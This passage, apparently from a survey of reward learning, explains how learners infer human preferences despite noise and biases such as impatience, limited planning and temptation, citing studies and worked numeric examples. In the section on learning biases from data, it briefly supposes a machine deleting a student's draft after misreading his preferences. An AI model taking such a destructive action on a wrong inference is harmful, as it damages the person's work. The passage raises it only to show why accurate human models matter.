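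A robot can combine different pieces of evidence, such as a demonstration, a push and a comparison, by multiplying their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the reward function. Each can have its own β. Without a common formula, a designer would need a separate theory of human error for pushing, pointing, talking and pressing switches, and a way to reconcile the theories.

The drawback is that the learner has to guess most of the lists. It knows for certain which options the person considered only in a comparison. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse, as with Freedman and colleagues' shopper, who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

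### Choosing a value for β

A learner that uses the formula needs a value for β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have usually either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

Since choices alone don't separate β from the size of a preference, Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by calibration. They give the teacher a reward function that the learner already knows, such as a score for each colour of square in a grid, and ask the teacher to act on it. The learner then picks the β that makes the teacher's responses most likely. If the known gap between two options is 1, a teacher who takes the better one 73% of the time has a β of 1, and one who takes it 88% of the time has a β of 2. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal about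 as well as their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be hard to arrange outside the laboratory, and mention that β and an unknown reward function could be estimated together instead.

In the simulations, twenty calibration responses were enough for the fitted β to do about as well as the true one. A β of 1 did much worse when the simulated teacher was very noisy. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the teacher slips and picks an option 2 units worse than the best. Under the true reward function, the learner gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−2β), which is 0.14 for a β of 1 and about 0.00005 for a β of 5. With a β of 5, a single slip therefore almost rules out the true reward function. A learner whose β is too low draws weaker conclusions from each choice, so slips mislead it more slowly.

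They therefore recommend erring towards a low β, partly because they claim that with a perfect teacher the true reward function is always among the most likely explanations, whatever β the learner assumes. This is not true in general. Suppose a perfect teacher picks A over B, and A may be better by 1 or by 2. At β = 1, the choice has a probability of 88% if the gap is 2 and 73% if it is 1, so the learner will favour the larger gap even if the smaller one is true. A β that is too low exaggerates how strongly people feel. That may be worth accepting to avoid confident mistakes about which option they prefer, but it matters if the learner has to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

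Underestimating β can also hurt when the learner decides what to ask for. In one simulation, the teacher was careless in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and careful in comparisons (β = 10). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both misjudged which kind of feedback was more informative and made worse inferences. Jeon and colleagues had found that a robot does best by asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later, but their simulated teacher made no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when β is low, even if it is equally low for both. A very noisy demonstrator may do almost anything, including many things that reveal nothing about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison limits the teacher to two informative options.

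Ghosal and colleagues put this view to a harder test by simulating three kinds of teacher whose errors weren't random. Some discounted the future too heavily, some attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β gave better results than setting it to 1 for the first two groups, but not for the third. Even where fitting β helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the actual bias.

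Fitting β can help with the woman who chooses between salad and doughnuts, but only a little. Suppose she did a calibration task at the same counter, where points made the salad better by 1, and she was as tempted as usual. She would still take the doughnut 80% of the time. The best-fitting non-negative β would be 0, so the learner would ignore her lunches and infer nothing about her tastes, which is better than becoming certain of the wrong preference.

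When the teacher's optimism varied, the best-fitting β also varied a lot between reward functions, so a value from the calibration tasks did not carry over to the real task. With short-sighted teachers, β stayed stable, but a stable β wasn't always enough. Noisy optimality could fit the behaviour of extremely short-sighted teachers almost perfectly, but it fit about equally well with every candidate reward function, so the learner could not tell which was true.

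Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made no real difference for the comparisons, which people already answered almost optimally. The largest gain came when the learner could choose what to ask for. Seven people is a very small sample, and the slippery controls produced the sort of error that noisy optimality handles best.

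### When some of the options are nearly the same

One objection applies even to a teacher with no biases. Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle by one route on the left or two almost identical routes on the right, all equally good. Noisy optimality gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts the walker will go right two times in three. Most people would expect something closer to half, because the real choice is between left and right.

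The learner turns this wrong prediction into a false preference. If it sees walkers go left half the time, the left route is twice as popular as either of the others. The formula then gives

R(left) − R(right) = (1/β) · ln( 0.5 / 0.25 ) = ln 2 / β

With n versions of the right-hand route, the error is ln n / β, and more observations don't reduce it. Economists and psychologists have known for decades that duplicates cause this problem in the choice rule from which noisy optimality is derived. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that the problem is worse in robotics. The options there are continuous movements, so nearly every path has countless close neighbours, and some have far more than others.

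Their repair divides each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s(ξ, ξ′) is the similarity of two paths. It is highest when their features are identical and falls along a bell curve as the features grow more different. If it is 1 for identical paths and 0 for very different ones, the sum is 1 for the left route and 2 for each right route. The weights are then 1, ½ and ½, which returns the prediction to 50% for each side.

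Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people, after excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between equally long routes to the left and right of an obstacle, with a plainly worse route added to catch inattentive participants, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two extra routes on the right with the same length and number of turns. Given the first group's choices, noisy optimality predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, while the repaired model predicts 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which differs significantly from the first prediction but not from the second.

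A learner using the standard formula would infer from the first group that people prefer the right side very slightly, by 0.10/β, and from the second that they prefer the left by 0.73/β, although the groups differed only in the number of ways to go right. The experiment is small and very simple, and 41% is compatible with the extra routes having some effect, but the result counts clearly against the standard formula.

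Whether the repair improves inferences is less certain. In simulations, each model inferred the reward more accurately when it had also generated the behaviour, as one would expect, so the case for the repair depends on people behaving as the repaired model assumes. Bobu and colleagues then asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. They didn't know the participants' true reward functions, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. The learner has to use a random sample of movements because it can't sum over all possible ones, so they checked how much its conclusions changed from one sample to another.

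With a single demonstration of the laptop task, the repaired model was more consistent for samples of up to 100 movements, and the difference disappeared at 300. With small samples, the standard model was more consistent when the learner pooled all twelve demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few demonstrations with unusual features dominate the standard model's conclusions. It would then reach the same answer each time, whether or not it was right.

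The repair keeps the central assumption that errors are random. A defender of noisy optimality can therefore adopt it, and only has to decide which features make two options similar.

### Where the assumption is most plausible

The evidence for noisy optimality comes mostly from roads, mazes and robot arms, and its defenders can reasonably limit their claim to similar tasks. Taxi drivers on their own streets are good subjects because practice tends to remove repeated mistakes that a person can notice. Short tasks also help because they leave little room for impatience. A maze may take a dozen moves, whereas Alice, the procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, had nine days to put off her task. The assumption is also safer when people can see what their actions will lead to, since misjudged probabilities were the one bias in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations for which fitting β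 did not help. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under certain conditions, small departures from the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

Someone showing a robot how far to keep a mug from a laptop does well on all these counts, once they are used to moving the arm. The woman at the lunch counter has plenty of practice at choosing lunch, but the effects on her health take years to appear.

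## The view that known human errors should be written into the model

Psychologists and economists have described many errors that people make repeatedly, some precisely enough to write as formulas. On this view, a learner should include those formulas in its model of behaviour. If the sight of a doughnut tempts people, the model should have a term for temptation, and the learner should estimate its strength along with the person's preferences.

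### Inferring preferences and errors together

The woman at the lunch counter prefers salad by 1 unit, but seeing a doughnut adds 2.39 to its appeal, so she takes the doughnut 80% of the time. If the learner's model includes this temptation at its correct strength, she is likely to take the doughnut whichever food she prefers, so each doughnut counts only slightly against the hypothesis that she prefers salad. Each salad makes that hypothesis about nine times likelier relative to the false one that she prefers doughnuts by 1.39. After ten typical lunches, eight doughnuts and two salads, the odds are about 16 to 1 that she prefers salad. The odds were 460 to 1 against it when the learner's model had no term for temptation.

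Usually the learner doesn't know the strength of the error and has to estimate it from the same behaviour. It then spreads its probability over pairs, each made up of a reward function R and a value b for the error:

P(R, b | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, b) · P(R) · P(b)

Her lunches determine only the difference between the temptation and her preference for salad, which is 1.39. No temptation and a preference for doughnuts of 1.39 would fit just as well, as would a temptation of 6.39 and a preference for salad of 5. The learner can separate the two if she also orders some lunches the evening before and only food in sight is tempting in the model. In the evening she orders salad 73% of the time, which implies a preference for salad of 1, so the temptation must be 2.39.

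Lowering β at the doughnut counter would be a cruder remedy. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to methods that adjust for the scenario alone, because they give less weight to every response in that scenario, including those of people who avoided the error. At the lunch counter, those people chose salad, and their choices are the learner's best evidence.

### Impatience, foreseen and unforeseen

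Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers preferences, false beliefs, impatience and noise together. It models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how impatient the person is. This factor falls steeply at first and then levels off. Someone may therefore take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

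Some people see this coming and others don't. A naive planner expects to go on ranking the options as they do today, while a sophisticated planner knows that the ranking will change. Both choose by the noisy-optimality formula, applied to

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

Here U is the reward and EU is the expected total. The two planners differ only in how they predict their own next action a′. The naive planner uses a delay of d + 1, so it evaluates the options as they look from today. The sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, so it evaluates them as they will look when the time comes.

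The paper's example is a walk through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The following numbers are invented. A doughnut is worth 6. One branch is three minutes away. The direct road to the café takes six minutes and passes the other branch after four. A longer road to the café takes eight minutes and avoids both branches.

Suppose k is 1 per minute, a café meal is worth 15 and a doughnut is worth 6. At the start, the meal looks better than a doughnut from the nearer branch (15/7 = 2.1 against 6/4 = 1.5). At the door of the second branch, with the café still two minutes away, the doughnut looks better (6 against 15/3 = 5). A naive walker sets out for the café but eats a doughnut at the second branch. A sophisticated walker foresees this and takes the longer road to the café, because even with the extra delay the meal is worth more than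 the nearer doughnut (15/9 = 1.7 against 1.5).

A learner can run this calculation backwards to infer the worth of the café meal from the walk. The table shows what each walk implies if the learner knows the other numbers and there is no noise. The optimal walker doesn't discount, but takes the shorter road when the two are otherwise equal.

| Walk | Optimal walker | Naive walker | Sophisticated walker |
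|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearer doughnut branch | Under 6 | Under 10.5 | Under 13.5 |
| Towards the café, stopping at the second branch | Never happens | 10.5 to 18 | Never happens |
| To the café by the longer road | Never happens | Never happens | 13.5 to 18 |
| Straight to the café | Over 6 | Over 18 | Over 18 |

If the walker is naive, a walk that ends in a doughnut shop shows that they value the café meal at between 1.75 and 3 times a doughnut. A learner that allows only for noise has to treat the same walk as a random error, because anyone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch.

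Evans and colleagues' learner also allows for the walker's ignorance. Suppose the noodle shop on the longer road has closed. Someone who takes that road to the café may be avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and found the shop shut. The learner assigns some probability to each explanation. Evans and colleagues wrote each type of walker as a short program and used general software to infer which settings would produce the observed walk, so adding a new bias requires only a small change to the program.

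### Comparing the learner with human judges

An imaginary walker has no true preferences to check the learner's inferences against. Evans and colleagues therefore compared those inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at judging what others want in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen two walks that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they knew the walker had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one.

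In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one saw the naive walk and 40 saw the sophisticated one. They favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. For example, the walker might not have known that the nearer doughnut branch was open, or might have liked the second branch better. The learner's three highest-scoring explanations for each walk were the same as the people's. Temptation scored lower because it can produce these walks only if the café's worth is in a narrow range, as in the table, while the rival explanations work for many values.

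In the third, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The learner gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A version of the learner without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues count this as support for their model, but the people split 27 to 23, which could easily happen by chance. Still, if people had simply counted choices, far more of them would have said doughnuts.

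### Planning a few steps at a time

Someone who leaves home without their keys has failed to think far enough ahead, but they don't want to be locked out. Failing to think ahead is a different error from impatience and needs a different model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that plans a few steps, acts, and plans again.

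The agent first draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will consider before acting. It explores forward from where it is, mostly following options that seem close to the goal by a rough measure, such as distance on a map. When the budget runs out, it adopts the path to the last situation it reached, even if this falls short of the goal. It keeps to that path until the path ends or something unexpected happens, and then draws a new budget.

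An observer infers the goal by keeping a collection of guesses about what the agent is thinking:

1. Each guess pairs a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The main tests used ten guesses per goal.
2. When the agent moves, the observer checks whether each guess has a plan for that moment. If not, it extends the plan by running the same limited search.
3. Guesses that predicted the agent's new position gain weight, and the others lose it.
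4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer drops weak ones and copies strong ones. It can also try out new goals, or new plans from the point where a guess went wrong.
5. The total weight of the guesses that share a goal gives that goal's probability.

The observer never has to plan much further ahead than the agent, whereas standard Bayesian IRL computes what to do in every situation, for every possible goal, before it can interpret any move.

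Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In one, an agent collects single-use keys to reach a gem behind locked doors. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through, and the average computing time per step. The last column is for a version of the noisy-optimality method that received the agent's whole path in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the situations that mattered.

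| Task (number of possible goals) | Limited planning | Noisy optimality | Noisy optimality, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

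MIT CSAIL's announcement of the work, *Building machines that better understand human goals*, reports 75% accuracy and a speed 20 to 150 times that of Bayesian IRL. The advantage depends on the size of the problem. Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate on the small taxi task, but on the gem and server tasks it did no better than a random guess because its calculations hadn't finished.

The table is therefore better evidence that limited planning saves computation than that it describes errors more accurately. When the path was known in advance, noisy optimality did better on every task by this late stage. Limited planning did better early on, leading on three of the four tasks after a quarter of the path.

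Many of the test paths came from the same planning model that the observer assumed, which made them easier to interpret. But the method also identified the goals of five real people 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% of the time in the spelling game. In a pilot study with eight people, its running estimates correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for noisy optimality. The two methods handled backtracking differently, for example. Noisy optimality easily explains a retraced step as a random slip, so its estimates still favoured a goal after the agent had turned away from it.

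Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added two more kinds of mistake. The agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out an action it didn't intend. In the spelling game, for instance, an agent might stack "paer" when it means "pear". People watching inferred the intended word at once, and so did the extended model. A model that assumed noisy optimality favoured "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

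The extended model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 people in the gem game, and 0.86 with that of 27 people in the spelling game. It was the best model overall, though simpler ones did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. When agents in the gem game took only a few false steps, a model with only random slips fitted the human judgements a little better. Noisy optimality also did well on planning mistakes in the spelling game, probably because an agent could undo them in one or two moves, so they looked like slips.

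Under noisy optimality, the probability of an action depends on how good it is, but not on how hard that is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue one. No reward function makes both choices optimal, but a limit on how far the agent looks ahead explains them.

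Their learner estimates this limit along with the rewards. In a test with five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead, it recovered the limits almost exactly and predicted 44% of new moves, compared with 20% for noisy optimality. These were ideal conditions, since the agents followed the model that the learner assumed. On human chess games and descriptions of colours, the method matched or outperformed noisy optimality, and the limits it inferred correlated with the players' skill.

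### When thinking has a cost

Stopping a search early can be sensible, because thinking takes time and effort. This is the idea behind resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe as the optimal use of limited computational resources. On Lieder's (2020) definition, people are rational if they think and decide by strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. One way to put this is that the best strategy maximises

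(expected value of the choice it leads to) − (cost of the thinking it takes)

The commuter who cares only about time gains 0.4 points by changing trains instead of going direct. If checking the connection each evening takes effort worth 0.5 points, she is better off boarding the direct train without checking. Her behaviour is optimal when the effort is included in the calculation.

The theory is attractive for a learner because it narrows down the errors to expect. It predicts that people will cut corners when little is at stake or when the best option is hard to work out. Lieder and Griffiths point out that without some restriction like this, infinitely many mental mechanisms could generate any given observation.

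However, the theory rules out little if the learner can choose whatever cost of thinking fits the data. A dislike of changing trains worth 0.5 points explains the commuter's evening route as well as a thinking cost of 0.5 does. Evidence from outside the observed behaviour could distinguish the two explanations. If her phone starts to show the faster route and she takes it, the cost of thinking probably kept her from taking it before.

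### How a bias can reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner with a correct model of a teacher's bias can sometimes learn more from that teacher than from a perfect one.

In the café example, suppose the meal is worth 8, 15 or 30, and a doughnut is worth 6 as before. An optimal walker goes straight to the café in all three cases, so the learner can't tell which value is right. A naive walker goes to the nearer doughnut branch if the meal is worth 8, stops at the second branch if it is worth 15, and walks past both if it is worth 30, so the learner can identify the value from a single walk. This advantage depends on what the learner needs to know, though. If the meal were worth either 5 or 8, an optimal walker would reveal which, while a naive one would go to the nearer doughnut branch in both cases.

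Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems an optimal teacher's behaviour gives no information about which candidate reward function is true, while a particular suboptimal teacher's behaviour identifies it completely. Their first proof uses an artificial teacher who follows a different policy for each reward function. The second shows that ordinary noisy optimality can have the same effect, because the frequency of mistakes reveals how strong a preference is.

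They also simulated eight departures from optimality, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The teachers acted in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions, and the learner knew exactly how each teacher erred. With enough data, seven of the eight departures had at least one setting that led to better inferences than optimal behaviour did. The exception was a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

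In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none. The far-sighted driver merged between two other cars under every reward function, but the short-sighted one overtook by going off the road if the reward function gave enough weight to speed.

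The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When the learner assumed that teachers with other biases were noisily optimal, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider, and the learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better. The harm from assuming the wrong model was far greater than the differences between biases.

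Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model was often enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy optimality, and so did one that confused two forms of short-sightedness. Larger mistakes than these could do more damage. Suppose a walker stops at the second doughnut branch because they like its doughnuts better. A learner that mistakes the walker for a naive planner will infer that they value the café meal up to three times as much as a doughnut, and may send them to the café. All the teachers in the study were simulated, so it also doesn't show how well anyone could identify the biases of a real person, who is likely to have several at once.

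### A teacher who is still learning

Some errors come from inexperience and fade with time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering they like thrillers best. What an observer can learn from such a person depends on how it assumes they improve.

If the observer assumes only that the teacher's average regret shrinks to zero, copying the teacher's latest choice is enough to find a nearly best action, but not to learn the rewards of the other actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if no single choice can lose more than 1, the copying observer's total regret exceeds the teacher's by at most 1. In a task with several states, the observer copies the teacher's latest choice in each state, and the excess is at most the number of states. But under this assumption alone, no method can guarantee an accurate prediction of how often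 a noisily optimal agent with the teacher's rewards would choose each option.

If the observer assumes instead that the teacher is noisily optimal and that the teacher's estimates of the rewards approach the true values, it can count how often the teacher has chosen each option and apply the formula for choice frequencies. For example, a commuter new to a city might choose evenly between two routes for 20 evenings, then settle into taking the better one 80% of the time. With β = 1, the true difference in reward between the routes is 1.39. After 40 evenings the better route's share is 65%, which gives an estimate of 0.62. After 200 evenings its share is 77% and the estimate is 1.21. The first 20 evenings stay in the count, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as more evenings are added.

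The theorem for this case limits the observer's total error with high probability. The limit has two parts, one for chance variation in the teacher's choices and one for the teacher's mistakes about the rewards. If the teacher's accumulated mistakes grow like the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks at about the same rate as in ordinary statistical sampling. A similar result holds for tasks with several states, if errors count for less in states the teacher rarely visits.

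Both assumptions rule out a teacher who never corrects a mistake that leaves them worse off. The commuter who overrates the risk of missing her connection is such a teacher if she always takes the direct train, because she never finds out how often she would have caught the connection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that noisy optimality doesn't capture limited thinking, since a teacher could follow it perfectly only if they estimated the rewards perfectly.

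### Missing errors and rival explanations

Each of these models covers only a few of the many errors people make. Alanqary and colleagues list several that theirs leaves out, including impatience, limited abilities and mistaken ideas about how the environment works. Researchers continue to model more errors. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models people who attend to only part of their surroundings, and uses the model to infer what simulated drivers were paying attention to in real traffic scenes.

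A learner may mistake an error missing from its model for one the model includes, as well as for noise or a preference. Suppose the woman at lunch takes doughnuts because her colleagues do. A learner whose model includes temptation may infer her preference correctly but suggest the wrong remedy, such as ordering before she is hungry, when she needs to eat with different people.

Comparing the learner with human judges doesn't solve this problem, because the judges may miss the same errors. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards. Each error added to the model also increases the computation needed. With ten possible values for each of six unknowns, the learner has to work out how a million possible people would plan. Some researchers therefore prefer to learn the teacher's decision process from data, without specifying the errors in advance.

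Defenders of explicit models can reply that the learner doesn't always need to know which error occurred to infer the goal. An agent that turns back for a key may have slipped or planned badly, but it wants the same gem in both cases. When Alanqary and colleagues asked people about the last two paths they had watched, most could tell when the agent had made a mistake (81% in the gem game and 70% in the spelling game). They correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time, but were generally good at inferring the goal.

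The reply fails when the rival explanations imply different preferences, as when someone walks past one branch of a doughnut shop and stops at another. More varied observations often help. If the person goes straight to the nearer branch after learning that it is open, they probably walked past it before because they didn't know that.

The woman's lunches are a harder case. In a rival to the temptation model, she prefers doughnuts by 1.39, and good intentions add 2.39 to the appeal of salad when she orders the evening before. Both models predict that she will choose salad 73% of the time in the evening and doughnuts 80% of the time at the counter, so no number of further orders of either kind could show which model is right.

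Offering her a binding commitment to her evening order, like the one that about half of the grocery customers accepted, may not help, because if she accepts in the evening, her good intentions may be the reason for that too. Some researchers argue that the difficulty is general, and have proved a theorem about how little behaviour can reveal without further assumptions. The learner in the doughnut example avoided the problem only because its designer had already decided that the lunchtime choices were the mistake.

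## The view that the teacher's decision process can be learned from data

A designer who writes human errors into a model has to know which errors to expect. The alternative is to also estimate the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, from examples.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a teacher's decision process can be learned from data. In one example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that models impatience as the only possible error may infer that he enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete his draft so that he could write it again. A learner that fitted his planning process to data could discover that he underestimates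 how long tasks take, even if its designer didn't know about this bias.

Examples of behaviour aren't enough by themselves, because any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher plans in the same way across similar tasks. Even then, someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible, and a learner that chose the second explanation would aim for the worst outcomes. To rule out that explanation, they also assume either that the learner knows what the teacher wanted in some of the tasks or that the teacher is close to optimal.

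### Fitting a planner

Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard method for calculating the value of actions. That method starts with the reward on each square of a grid, then repeatedly updates each square's value using the values of its neighbours. The network learns its own update rule, so it can plan like someone who ignores distant rewards or overestimates the risk of slipping.

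The learner can use the network in two directions. If it knows the rewards, it can adjust the network until the network's policies match the teacher's. If it already has a fitted network, it can adjust the rewards until the policies match. The first algorithm does one and then the other. It fits the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second algorithm has no known rewards and works in three steps:

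1. It simulates 7,000 optimal agents with random rewards and trains the network to plan as they do.
2. It keeps the network fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain the teacher's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.
3. Starting from that network and those rewards, it adjusts both together to improve the match.

The teachers were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One was optimal. Two were impatient, one naive and one sophisticated, like the walkers in the doughnut example. One planned only a few steps ahead, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. Each of the six had a version with random noise and one without. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred reward function, averaged over the teachers in each group.

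| What the learner did | Teachers without noise | Teachers with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed noisy optimality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Fitted the planner on known rewards first | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Fitted planner and rewards together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumed optimality, with exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The first four rows all use the value iteration network, so they differ only in what the learner assumed or learned about the teacher. On average, both algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. But with noiseless teachers they did no better than assuming optimality, and with noisy teachers the second algorithm barely improved on assuming noisy optimality. The second algorithm's main advantage was that it did not require specifying the kind of teacher in advance. Learning the teacher's errors helped most clearly with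 noisy, impatient teachers, for whom the first algorithm recovered about 99% of the reward, compared with about 76% when assuming noisy optimality.

Shah and colleagues suggest why assuming optimality did so well with noiseless teachers. As long as the teacher ends up on the best square, the learner can identify that square, and going there and staying is nearly the best policy. A task that required weighing several rewards against each other would have been a harder test.

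The learner in the last row plans by exact calculation instead of with a network. It did better than both algorithms with every noiseless teacher, including the five whose errors it ignored. The network plans only approximately, and it lost more reward through the approximation than it gained by learning the errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that "at least for the foreseeable future" learners will need a middle way between flexible models and known human biases. With noisy teachers, both algorithms did better than the exact planner, which collected only about half the reward because it didn't allow for noise.

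Without the near-optimal start, the second algorithm's score fell to 2.6%. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72% of the optimal teacher's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start.

The second algorithm therefore depends on a weaker form of the assumption it was meant to replace. It would probably not correctly infer the preferences of the woman at the lunch counter, who takes the food she judges worse 80% of the time. A learner that starts from a near-optimal planner can fit her choices by giving doughnuts a higher reward, so it does not need to change the planner.

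### Learning a person's habits as they act

Both algorithms need thousands of examples. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a model that can learn one person's consistent errors within minutes. Noisy optimality treats each choice as an independent random draw, so if the learner already knows the reward function, a person's past mistakes don't change its prediction of their next action. In the paper's example, someone walks to work by the same slow route four days in a row, and noisy optimality still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

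Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of separate choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn on average. Better policies are still more likely, but in this model each person has one policy and keeps to it, so every action is evidence about which policy that is. A separate setting controls how habitual the learner expects people to be.

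Suppose a learner knows that the commuter cares only about time, so that changing trains is better by 0.4 points. Suppose also that she has only three possible policies, which take the direct train on 10%, 50% or 90% of evenings. If β is 1 and J counts a single evening, the learner starts by giving these policies probabilities of 39%, 33% and 28%, and predicts a 46% chance that she will go direct. After she takes the direct train four evenings in a row, it gives the third policy a probability of 90% and raises its prediction to 86%. A learner that assumed noisy optimality would have predicted 40% throughout.

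A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. The training favours both high-reward policies and variety among them. They then ran 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network on the results to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones. The method requires the reward function and a model of the environment, but no human data.

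The model was tested on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, in three kitchens. Noisy optimality predicted the players' next actions no better than chance, while the new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players. This comparison somewhat understates how well noisy optimality predicts actions, because players stayed put in most of the recorded steps. With those steps left out, noisy optimality predicted better, but still not as well as the other two.

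The new model was also more useful than noisy optimality for training a robot to cook with a partner, although the partner in this test was a network that imitated human players. Robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't. Laidlaw and Dragan think this may be because robots with memory are harder to train.

The game's scoring rules supplied the reward function throughout, so these results concern prediction and cooperation. Laidlaw and Dragan leave the inference of unknown rewards to future work, but argue that a model is unlikely to infer an unknown reward if it can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known.

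The commuter example shows how the inference might change. Under noisy optimality, five evenings on the direct route raised the probability that she dislikes changing trains from 50% to 92%. With the three policies above, the probability reaches 55% after one evening and 59% after five, and it never exceeds 60%, however many more evenings the learner observes. The learner treats the evenings as signs of a single habit, which is weak evidence of what she wants. It still favours the wrong conclusion if she has merely misjudged the connection, but it doesn't become certain.

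This caution depends on how the model counts the time a habit wastes. If J added up the lost minutes over a year, a wasteful habit would seem almost impossible for someone who cares only about time, and the learner would again be confident that she dislikes changing. The formula still assumes that people are usually near-optimal, and Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that it may fail for people who are far from optimal.

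### Going straight from behaviour to reward

If a learner has examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. One part of the network condenses a set of demonstrations into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and true rewards over many tasks.

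In this method, a demonstration can be something other than an attempt at the task, such as a gesture or a consistently mistaken movement, as long as the training examples show which rewards go with it.

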